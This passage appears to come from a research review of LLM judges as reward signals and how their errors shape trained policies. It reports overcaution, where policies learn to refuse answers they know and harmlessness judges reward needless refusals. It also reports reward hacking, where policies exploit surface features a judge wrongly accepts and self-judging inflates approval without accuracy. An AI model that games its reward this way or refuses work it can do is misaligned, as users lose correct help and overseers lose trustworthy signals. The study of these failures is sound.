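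Claude Sonnet 3.7's score on *RewardBench 2* shows that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on how it is used. The factuality test includes only items on which this model's choice of the most accurate response matched GPT-4o's label. Yet as an ordinary judge, the model scored only 73.3% on those items. Perhaps it did worse because the ordinary prompt asks about quality in general, or because its verdicts vary between attempts and some of the earlier matches were lucky.

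Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested remedies for both problems on newer models. For each category, they added one sentence to the benchmark's prompt to make the criterion specific. For factuality, they told the judge to focus on whether the response was factually correct and free of false or unsupported claims. For safety, they told it to focus on whether the response appropriately refused harmful requests. They settled the wording before collecting any data. To reduce random variation, they asked for eight separate scores for each response and averaged them.

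| Method | GPT-5.4, safety | GPT-5.4, factual accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4.6, safety | Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt, one score | 87.3% | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.6% |
| Specific criterion, one score | 90.6% | 77.9% | 84.7% | 75.7% |
| General prompt, eight scores | 92.1% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 84.7% |
| Specific criterion, eight scores | 93.2% | 89.1% | 91.9% | 87.1% |

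Averaging helped with factual accuracy far more than naming the criterion did. GPT-5.4's gain of 1.5 points from the factuality sentence alone is within the margin of error. Both models gained 2.4 points from the sentence when they gave eight scores, so it probably helps a little.

Averaging several scores for each response works partly because it breaks ties. The judge can give only whole numbers from 1 to 10, and Lail and Markham count a tie for first place as a failure. Suppose a judge gives an accurate response 8 points 60% of the time and 7 points otherwise, and gives an inaccurate one 8 points only 30% of the time and 7 otherwise. With one score each, the accurate response wins 42% of the time and ties 46%. Averaging eight scores for each raises its win rate to 84%. In the actual experiment, averaging cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% of items to 4.5%.

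So part of the apparent weakness on facts came from the scoring method. Using both remedies narrowed the gap between GPT-5.4's two scores from 11 points to 4. The model had the knowledge to make finer distinctions than one whole number could express. But averaging can't supply knowledge that a judge lacks. The small GPT-5.4 nano rose from 45.6% to 67.9% on factual accuracy, still far behind GPT-5.4. Lail and Markham also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these scores may understate what they can do. A Stanford site with results for 188 judges does not class *RewardBench 2* as saturated.

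### Training one judge on several criteria

A judge trained further on one set of criteria may get worse at another. *VERA* (2026) adapted judges built on Qwen3 using general preference data, without a safety objective. Their scores rose on the five other parts of RewardBench 2, including factuality, but the 8-billion-parameter judge's safety score fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, and the 14-billion-parameter judge's fell from 81.1% to 57.3%. This is the reverse of the transfer from harmlessness to factual accuracy, but it shows that a judge can get better at factuality while getting much worse at safety.

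The obvious remedy is to train on every criterion that matters. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, examined the drawbacks of doing this. They trained generative judges, which write a critique before choosing between two responses, on about 25,000 pairs each for mathematics, code and safety. The usual method is reinforcement learning that rewards the judge when its verdict matches the label. The table gives averages over four tests in each area, for judges built on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

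| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics | 83.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics and code | 84.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| All three, usual method | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| All three, RM-OPD | 86.0% | 73.9% | 78.6% |
| Three separate specialists | 86.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |

The judge trained only on mathematics is a strict test of transfer. Compared with an untrained baseline, it was nearly 6 points better at judging code, which also depends on correctness, and nearly 4 points worse at judging safety. The results for the specialists cover only their own areas, so we can't tell how training on safety labels alone would have affected judgements of correctness.

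Adding safety data to the other two kinds of data raised the safety score by 19 points and the code score by one point, but lowered the mathematics score by about 3. The drop in mathematics was small, given that two of the four mathematics tests have fewer than 200 items.

Su and colleagues explain interference with a formula for how one small step of joint training changes the loss in area e:

change in loss ≈ −η · [λₑ‖gₑ‖² + Σ λ_d⟨gₑ, g_d⟩].

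Here η is the learning rate, gₑ is the gradient for area e, λₑ is the weight given to that area, and the sum runs over the other areas d. The first term always reduces the loss. Each of the other terms also reduces it if that area's gradient points in broadly the same direction as gₑ, and increases it if the gradient points in broadly the opposite direction. Suppose mathematics and safety have equal weights of 1, with gradients of length 1 and 3 and a cosine of −0.4 between them. The bracket for mathematics is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so its loss rises even though the step includes mathematics data. The loss on safety still falls, since its bracket is 9 − 1.2 = 7.8.

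The other problem they identify is that the usual reward depends only on the verdict, so a careful critique and a careless one receive the same reward if they reach the same verdict. In one hand-picked example, the judge trained by the usual method labels a solution correct, then chooses a wrong one because it is shorter.

RM-OPD separates learning the criteria from combining them. It first trains a specialist judge for each area and freezes it. A new judge then writes its own critiques, and the specialist for that area assesses each token. The training signal for a token is

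log(probability under the specialist) − log(probability under the new judge).

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the new judge gives it 0.2, the signal is log 3, or about +1.1, and training makes the new judge more likely to produce that token. So the new judge gets feedback on its reasoning as well as its verdict.

RM-OPD reweights the areas to count equally, because critiques of mathematics are long and would otherwise dominate an average over tokens. They made up 63% of the tokens, against 15% for safety. Without the reweighting, scores fell by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety, and hardly changed in mathematics. RM-OPD also shows each specialist written criteria that the new judge never sees, so the judge has to learn them through training. This raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, with the largest gain in safety, and lengthened the average critique from 3,488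 tokens to 4,395.

With RM-OPD, adding safety data lowered the mathematics score by only 1 point. The combined judge even beat the safety specialist, but that advantage depends on the starting model. Over a wider set of 16 tests, the combined judge built on DeepSeek averaged 76.1%, compared with 75.1% for the specialists. The one built on Qwen 2.5 averaged 75.4%, 2 points below its specialists but 4 points above the usual method.

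Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) tested another approach to interference, *CARE-RL*, on policies rather than judges. The method trains on one area at a time and records the main directions in which each stage changes the model's weights. In later stages, it shrinks any part of an update that runs against those directions to a fifth of its size. The resulting policies scored about 1 point higher on average than those trained with the best competing method, but none of the areas was safety or factual accuracy.

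Safety training can also fail to carry over to a different safety test. On the safety pairs in *RMB*, some of which require choosing the better of two harmless responses, the Qwen 2.5 model scored 78.4% before joint training. After joint training that included safety data, it scored 72.2% with the usual method and 73.9% with RM-OPD.

Su and colleagues did not train on factual accuracy, but they ran one test that comes close to measuring it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the chat part of the benchmark RM-Bench pairs a GPT-4o response with a copy containing inserted factual errors, and the judge has to tell the two apart. Chance is 50%. The untrained DeepSeek model scored 59.4%, the jointly trained judge 58.1%, and the RM-OPD judge 61.0%. With only 129 prompts, differences this small could easily be luck. Training on mathematics, code and safety made these judges much better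 in all three areas but barely changed their ability to spot a factual error, even though the safety criteria shown to the RM-OPD specialist included an instruction to verify facts.

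## How judging errors change what training rewards

Both the kind and the number of mistakes an unreliable judge makes affect what a policy learns from it. Wrong labels can distort a reward model, and wrong rewards can distort the policy. If the mistakes are random, simple algebra predicts both effects. Experiments have tested parts of that algebra, mostly in mathematics and code, and often with errors researchers added deliberately. None used a judge trained on harmlessness, so they provide indirect evidence about transfer.

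### From labels to the reward model

Suppose a careful labeller would prefer response a to response b with probability p, and chance then flips a share η of the labels. A label favours a if the labeller preferred a and no flip occurred, or if the labeller preferred b and a flip did occur:

observed preference = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p.

With p = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.74. While η is below one half, the response that should win still wins more often, so a reward model with enough data learns the right order. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the order reverses.

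Flipping labels at a rate η below one half still weakens the training signal. When η is 0.2, a 90% preference appears as 74%, which under the Bradley–Terry model reduces the score gap that the policy learns from 2.2 to about 1.05. Flips also multiply the preferred response's lead over 50% by 1 − 2η, so settling a close pair with the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many when η is 0.2.

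Errors that cluster on one kind of question can do much more damage. If a fifth of the pairs concern popular misconceptions, and an AI labeller gets 75% of those wrong and all the others right, its overall error rate is only 15%. But on the misconceptions, the observed preference for the true answer is 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.30, so a reward model that can recognise such questions learns to score the false answer higher.

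Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, argue that uneven noise is normal in preference data. If a user asks for a meeting at 10 AM and one response books 2 PM, labellers will agree. If one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, they often won't. When a developer knows the flip rate for an item, a corrected loss can cancel the noise on average:

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × (loss on the given label) − η × (loss on the opposite label)] / (1 − 2η).

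This version assumes equal flip rates in both directions, but Pan and colleagues allow them to differ. The rates generally can't be estimated from the noisy labels alone, so their method uses a small set of clean labels. For factual accuracy, the clean labels would have to come from people who know the answers or from reliable sources, because more labels from the same judge would repeat its mistakes.

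### From the reward to the policy

Now consider a judge that gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. The Youden index, J, is the share of right responses it accepts minus that false positive rate. If the policy is right with probability q, then

expected reward = q × (share of right responses accepted) + (1 − q) × (false positive rate)
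= false positive rate + J × q.

The first term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy scores higher. J alone therefore determines how much the policy is rewarded for being right. A perfect judge has J = 1, a useless one has J = 0, and a judge with negative J rewards the policy for being wrong.

If the judge assesses two responses independently, prefers one it accepts to one it rejects, and otherwise picks at random, its ranking accuracy is (1 + J)/2. A judge that ranks 60% of true–false pairs correctly therefore has J = 0.2, and one that ranks 45% correctly has J = −0.1.

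Under a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy described earlier gives each response its starting probability times a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). The average reward of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by J, so training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

e^(J/β).

The table shows the result for a policy that starts at 50% correct.

| J | Correct after training, β = 0.5 | Correct after training, β = 0.05 |
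|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.2 | 40% | 2% |

A poor judge does little good or harm when the penalty is heavy. If the penalty is light, even a poor judge can train the policy to be almost always right or almost always wrong, depending on the sign of J.

The formula's most important assumption is that the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is right. It also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy and that J stays constant, but J could easily fall as the policy improves. Suppose Zhou and colleagues' judge, which caught 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong model's, accepted 90% of right solutions from both. Its J would drop from 0.58 for the weak model to 0.07 for the strong one. Because training multiplies the odds of a right answer, a policy that never gives the right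 answer can't learn it this way.

A harmlessness judge is likely to break the main assumption, since it may score refusals differently from answers. For example, a judge might give an average reward of 0.5 to right answers, 0.4 to wrong ones and 0.9 to refusals. If the policy starts with 45% right answers, 45% wrong answers and 10% refusals, and β is 0.1, the ideal policy refuses 90% of the time. It gives a right answer 7% of the time, about a sixth as often as before, even though the judge ranks right answers above wrong ones. The answers that remain are 73% correct, up from 50%.

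### Tests with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested whether the sign of J decides the direction of learning. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt. It learns from how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If x is the share of wrong responses, their simplest equation for its change over time is

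dx/dt = −(learning rate) × (J/s) × x²(1 − x)²,

where s is that standard deviation. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative.

The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, which they randomly flipped at fixed rates. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

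| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction matched the prediction every time. The last row shows a risk for transfer. A judge with J = −0.1 would still rank about 45% of pairs correctly, and harmlessness-only reward models have scored far lower than that on some helpfulness tests.

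The two judges with J = 0.3 gave different results, and s may explain why. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, s is 0.19 with the judge that makes only false negatives and 0.44 with the one that makes only false positives. Learning should therefore start more than twice as fast with the first judge. It rejects nearly everything, so each of its rare acceptances has a larger effect on training.

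Rad and colleagues also predict that random noise slows learning without changing the final result. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the policies trained with noisier judges were still behind. The runs also had no KL penalty. By their analysis, adding one would make the policy settle at a level that depends on J, as in the formula above, so longer training would not close the gap.

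The 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed mostly agree that random errors slow learning, but tolerance for these errors varies greatly. In one study, a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was still 0.4. In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and setup.

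Training with a judge that has J = 0 doesn't always produce the result the theory predicts. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards largely vanished on a newer test, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Qwen may have memorised test questions, but researchers still disagree about the explanation. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so some findings about noise may apply only to Qwen.

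Asking the judge several times, as Lail and Markham did, reduces random errors. A judge that accepts 70% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.4, and a majority vote over five independent verdicts raises this to 0.67. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) reports that the success rate of its phone-operating agents rose from 72.5% to 77.4% after the developers began judging each attempt five times. They also split each verdict into separate checks, so repetition may explain only part of the increase.

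### Errors that the policy can learn to use

A systematic error depends on some recognisable feature of the question or response. If the policy can produce that feature, training can change how often the error occurs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding known errors to an otherwise perfect judge. The policies had to add and subtract several decimal numbers. They got about 20% right at first and about 90% after training with the perfect judge.

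Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the judge rejected every right answer written in English. Nearly all right answers were in English at the start, so J was close to 0, but a Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A policy can't work around the errors this way if the judge rejects every answer in a subject, perhaps because it lacks knowledge of the subject. Egashira and colleagues point out that the policy then gets no useful signal there.

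Systematic false positives did lasting damage to training. One judge accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, as a lenient judge of scientific measurements might. By about step 50, almost every response earned the full reward, so greater accuracy brought little extra reward and the policy's progress stalled. Accepting near misses only above or only below the right answer halved the range of accepted errors but made the outcome worse, apparently because it pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

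Other judges accepted any response with a particular surface feature, and the result depended on what came with that feature. When it accompanied mostly sound working, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When it accompanied invented calculations, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect judge. Egashira and colleagues measured this with "conditional advantage", which is how much better than average the responses with a feature really are. Features with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, but usually faded if they were rare.

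The formula for the ideal policy shows how an error that is barely noticeable at first can later dominate. Suppose a policy starts with 50% right answers, 49% ordinary wrong answers and 1% wrong answers with a feature that the judge always accepts. The judge also accepts 80% of right answers and no ordinary wrong ones, so its false positive rate is only 2% and J is 0.78. The table shows what happens as the developer loosens the KL penalty.

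| Penalty weight β | Right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 48% | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 1.00 |

The reward rises throughout, but accuracy rises and then collapses. If the same number of errors were random, lightening the penalty would keep improving accuracy. The policy stops giving right answers only because the judge accepts the feature more reliably than it accepts right answers. In line with this, Gupta and Joshi report that a policy did not exploit a feature that the judge accepted only half the time.

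Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models of the kind common in RLHF. Gupta and Joshi conclude that programs that check final answers have the same weakness, although rewards based on them later seemed safer because such programs look harder to fool than a learned score. They also conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

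*VerifyBench* tested the effect of natural judging errors by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems, using several judges that could see the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with a benchmark accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. Half of the benchmark's responses are right and half wrong, so 81% accuracy means a J of about 0.62. Random errors at that rate should have slowed learning without reversing it, so the judges' errors were probably systematic, or more common on the policy's responses than on the benchmark's. With so few judges and one policy, the experiment can't show where between 81% and 92% the change occurs, or whether other policies would have the same threshold.

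The result is worrying for judges without an answer key. *VerifyBench* also tested 12 language models with the key removed, and none scored above 80.2%. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% with the key to 78.9% without it. Stronger models have appeared since, and nobody has established that the same threshold applies without a key, but a judge of new scientific questions would usually not have one.

When Egashira and colleagues replaced a faulty judge with a perfect one on every tenth training step, policies that would have levelled off mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse took a perfect judge on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the feature that the faulty judge rewarded and combined it with correct work.

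A preference for refusals would be a dangerous systematic error in a harmlessness judge, because a policy can refuse any question without knowing anything about the subject. Gupta and Joshi separate errors in applying a criterion from errors in the criterion itself, and note that a better judge fixes only the first kind. A preference for refusals would be the second kind, so a more accurate harmlessness judge could reward needless refusals more consistently.

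### Errors that do no harm, or help

Some errors have little effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved this for a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. In the simplest case, the score that the policy uses to choose a response changes at the rate

(probability of the response) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

A wrong reward therefore usually does no harm if it is below the policy's average reward, because training still discourages that response. The exception is when the response is actually the best one. A wrong reward also matters little when the policy almost never gives the response, provided training does not run too long.

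An error can even speed up learning if it scores a mediocre response too low. Suppose a policy gives the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula, the mediocre response gains at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the best one at only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The policy moves quickly towards the mediocre response and can then take a very long time to leave it. If the judge wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy no longer moves towards it, and the best response can take over sooner.

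In the water example, "below 100 °C" might be the mediocre answer and "about 90 °C" the best one. A judge that gives the vague answer most of the credit could stall the policy at that answer. Giving middling scores to unnecessary refusals can also stall the policy, even when right answers score higher. But the proof doesn't mean developers should punish vague answers in general. A vague true answer is better than a precise false one, and a policy that doesn't know the temperature has no best answer to find.

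Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. The model sometimes learned only the easier instruction when it got half credit for each, but it could learn both when it got credit only for following them together. Both schemes tended to work well when the instructions were about equally easy at the start.

These results imply that ranking accuracy is a crude guide to a judge's value, because it counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model that stood in for the truth. They also devised a version of ranking accuracy that does not count a mistake if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but no version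 reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. *RewardBench 2* similarly found a weak link between benchmark scores and the performance of trained policies.

### When a less accurate judge trains a better policy

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy and training value on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that a response met. The judge marked each criterion true or false in one version and rated it from 0 to 10 in another. The researchers trained two small Qwen policies with each of two judges and scored them on four tests, which gave 16 comparisons.

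Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Yet that judge's verdicts were less accurate with ratings in all four settings where the researchers measured them. Ratings likely still trained better policies because they produced fewer ties between responses, as they did in every setting. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses, so if all eight responses to a question get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. A few wrong distinctions may therefore harm training less than ties do.

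Asking the judge to assess all the criteria in one call, rather than in separate calls, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. In all eight, the judge more often gave every response in a group the same reward. Policies trained with the single call beat those trained with separate calls in only 6 of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge also became more lenient, accepting more of the criteria that responses had met but also more of those they hadn't.

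Most of the differences were small. In one typical case, ratings raised the score on medical questions from 0.321 to 0.326, with a standard deviation of about 0.005 between runs. The labels for measuring accuracy were majority votes of three stronger language models, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the final policies. If that model makes the same factual error as the training judge, a policy that learns the error would look more accurate.

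## Which of a judge's errors the trained model inherits

A policy trains on a limited set of questions and then answers users' new ones without the judge, so the harm from a judging error depends on whether the policy carries the error over to those questions. Yue and Vance published the most detailed evidence on this in November 2026, but they did not use a judge trained on harmlessness, so their results bear only indirectly on transfer from harmlessness to factual accuracy.

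### A choice between answering and abstaining

Yue and Vance trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer short trivia questions or reply "I don't know". Each of the 814 runs used 750 training questions, and most used a KL penalty. An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. If the grader makes no mistakes, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the model is more likely than not to be right.

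Yue and Vance used an answer key as one grader, along with five judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters that did not see the key. They also used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, without the key, and gave the key to one of the small judges. For causal tests, they built graders with errors they chose.

Each small judge returns a probability that an answer is correct. With a threshold of 50%, the judge built on Qwen accepted 70–80% of answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. They used the questions about the best-known subjects in PopQA, a trivia dataset, and 83% of Llama's answers to these were right. A judge that accepts 35% of these answers must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83 = 58% of the right ones,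 however accurate its probabilities are. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was 98%.

### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy mostly learned that answer for that question only. On training questions, judges accepted their own policies' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a rule that no policy could detect. After training, it accepted 83–85% of its policy's wrong answers on training questions and 35–36% on new ones, as expected by chance.

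Policies trained on correct verdicts also learned little about new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained policy using a simple rule. The untrained policy samples 32 answers to every question and abstains on the questions where its answers agree least, matching the trained policy's abstention rate. On a scale of 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but both gains are within the margin of error.

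Tracking individual answers gives a similar result. With these three graders, training changed 1.5 to 2.0 answers in a hundred from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Some of these changes came from the policy switching between answers it already gave, because they also happened when the reward contained no outside knowledge. After subtracting them, Yue and Vance attributed about one correction per hundred answers to the grader's knowledge. A reward can only favour answers that the policy already produces, and learning that Vienna was the capital of Austria-Hungary doesn't help the policy name the capital of Yugoslavia. In this setting, even a perfect judge of factual accuracy could have taught the policy very few facts beyond the training questions.

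The form of an answer is an exception, because a policy can use the same form for any question. When a grader accepted wrong answers if they were long, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Training with another judge led Llama to answer the questions in one dataset in full sentences, and about a third of its previously wrong answers became right.

### Verdicts on a kind of question

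To test whether a judge's doubts about a whole category carry over to the trained model, Yue and Vance wrote questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day countries, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day capitals. The strict judges rejected right answers about former states much more often than right answers about present-day countries.

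The PopQA training set had 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training with this judge, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had named correctly before, but only 1% of the present-day ones. The table shows Llama's PopQA results with different graders.

| Grader | Reward on new questions, by true answers | Questions refused | Known former-state capitals refused |
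|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the key | 84.2 | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, 50% threshold | 81.7 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the key | 81.0 | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen judge, strictest setting | 69.0 | 61% | 98% |

The untrained policy scored 80.7. A developer might reasonably choose the setting in the fourth row, because it cut wrong answers from 18% to 6% while hardly reducing reward. Policies trained at this setting still lost two-fifths of the category on average, with losses in individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%. Two of the other small judges did little damage at this setting.

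To test whether the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge in the training loop with a grader that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the lenient setting, except on the twelve answers, where they set the verdicts by hand. Llama refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. They trained three policies each way, with refusal rates of 0%, 1% and 13% when the answers were accepted and 79%, 93% and 100% when they were rejected.

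The researchers repeated the test with a copy of another judge's rejections at the strictest setting and varied how many of the twelve answers the grader rejected.

| Right answers rejected, of 12 | Capitals refused by Llama | Capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

A rough calculation suggests why rejecting four correct answers can have such a large effect. Llama got five of the 17 former-state questions wrong, and a strict grader rejects nearly all wrong answers. If the grader accepts the twelve correct answers, answering earns 12/17 = 0.71 on average, more than the 0.5 for abstaining. If it rejects four of the twelve, the average falls to 8/17 = 0.47, and a policy that treats all such questions alike does better by refusing every one. Real policies don't follow this rule exactly, since Llama refused 31% even with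 no rejections and Qwen changed more gradually.

The same reasoning also fits the finding that policies took their judges' tendencies to extremes. At the strictest setting, Llama refused to give 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. But one judge rejected just under half (46%) of Llama's right answers about present-day countries, and the policies it trained refused only 5% of them.

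A doubt can spread in this way only if the policy can recognise the kind of question. In one test, a grader rejected most right answers to eight types of question, and 77–87% of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones. When the grader instead rejected most right answers to a random half of the questions of every type, about 4% of the effect carried over.

Besides questions about capitals, Llama policies trained with strict judges also refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that the untrained model had answered correctly and consistently. The refusal rate on these questions was 42% after training with graders that were equally strict but rejected right answers at random, and 3% after training with the answer key.

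### Knowledge that the policy withholds

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the trained Llama policy gave the right answer for 94% of the former-state capitals it had refused to name. Training had changed whether it answered but left most of its knowledge intact.

False rejections can do worse damage when they fall on every kind of question. One dataset's answer key accepted only a few wordings, so it rejected 37–39% of right answers. Four of six Qwen policies trained with it ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, they were right on 4% of new questions, down from 26% before training.

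The loss of a category is hard to see in overall scores, because a strict judge changes which questions the policy refuses more than how many. Policies trained with strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often after training with random rejections. In the hand-set test at the lenient setting, the policies that had given up the category abstained on 6% of new questions overall, while those that had kept it abstained on 8%. Their average rewards were 71.4 and 74.1, a gap too small to lead anyone to check the questions about capitals. To find the loss, a developer would have to think of the right kinds of question and measure refusals for each.

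A weak judge may be worse than no judge for teaching a policy when to abstain. Yue and Vance rewarded each policy for giving the answer that at least 20 of its 32 samples drawn before training agreed on, and for abstaining when there was no such agreement. This method used no outside knowledge, yet on average it scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key and kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. It did 3.4 points worse than the key where the untrained model was overconfident, so developers still need some labelled answers to set the cutoff.

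These results come from small models that gave answers of a few words. The effect was weaker in three even smaller policies, and nobody has tested it in models near the frontier. The finding that knowledge survives also depends on the KL penalty. Without it, 22–94% of answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by about half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

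Accepting wrong answers can have wider effects when responses contain more than a name or a date. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou trained Qwen models on school mathematics by self-play. A model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou limited the model's reasoning when it wrote answers so that it would make plenty of mistakes. On separate test problems, the judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% after two rounds, while the share of right answers stayed at about 20%.

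The judge's Youden index fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so its verdicts became almost unrelated to correctness. In a control run, Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the answer key. The judge's acceptance rate then hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's reward caused the inflation in its acceptance rate.

These errors carried over to new problems, unlike most of those in Yue and Vance's experiments. Yue and Vance's exception for form may explain the difference, since a policy that writes more than a bare answer has more features it can reuse. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different training algorithms.

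A judge's errors can do more damage when the policy is wrong more often. If a share q of the policy's answers is right, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most 1 − q. In Zhou's main experiment, that limit was 79 points and the actual gap reached 74. On TruthfulQA, where the policy started at 89% truthful, the limit was only 11 points and no inflation appeared. TruthfulQA was the study's only test of general factual accuracy, so the study doesn't show what would happen on questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

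Zhou found that even when the judge was told to work out the problem for itself, it accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the proposed answer both times, so it had been able to solve the problems but had relied on the proposed answer instead of working independently.

A judge that commits to its own answer first accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed the share of problems it gets wrong, which was 7% here. When Zhou used a stricter judge as the reward, one that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics barely changed.

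The method works only if the judge can usually solve the problem. In a programming test, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse. Krumdick and colleagues similarly found that writing an answer first hurt GPT-4o's judgements on questions it couldn't answer. The method also requires a final answer that a program or model can match, which many scientific questions don't have.

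### Why juries help little

When several judges vote, the others can outvote one judge's mistake, which works well if their mistakes are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far from independent the mistakes of nine language models from seven families were. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

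If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do so less than once.

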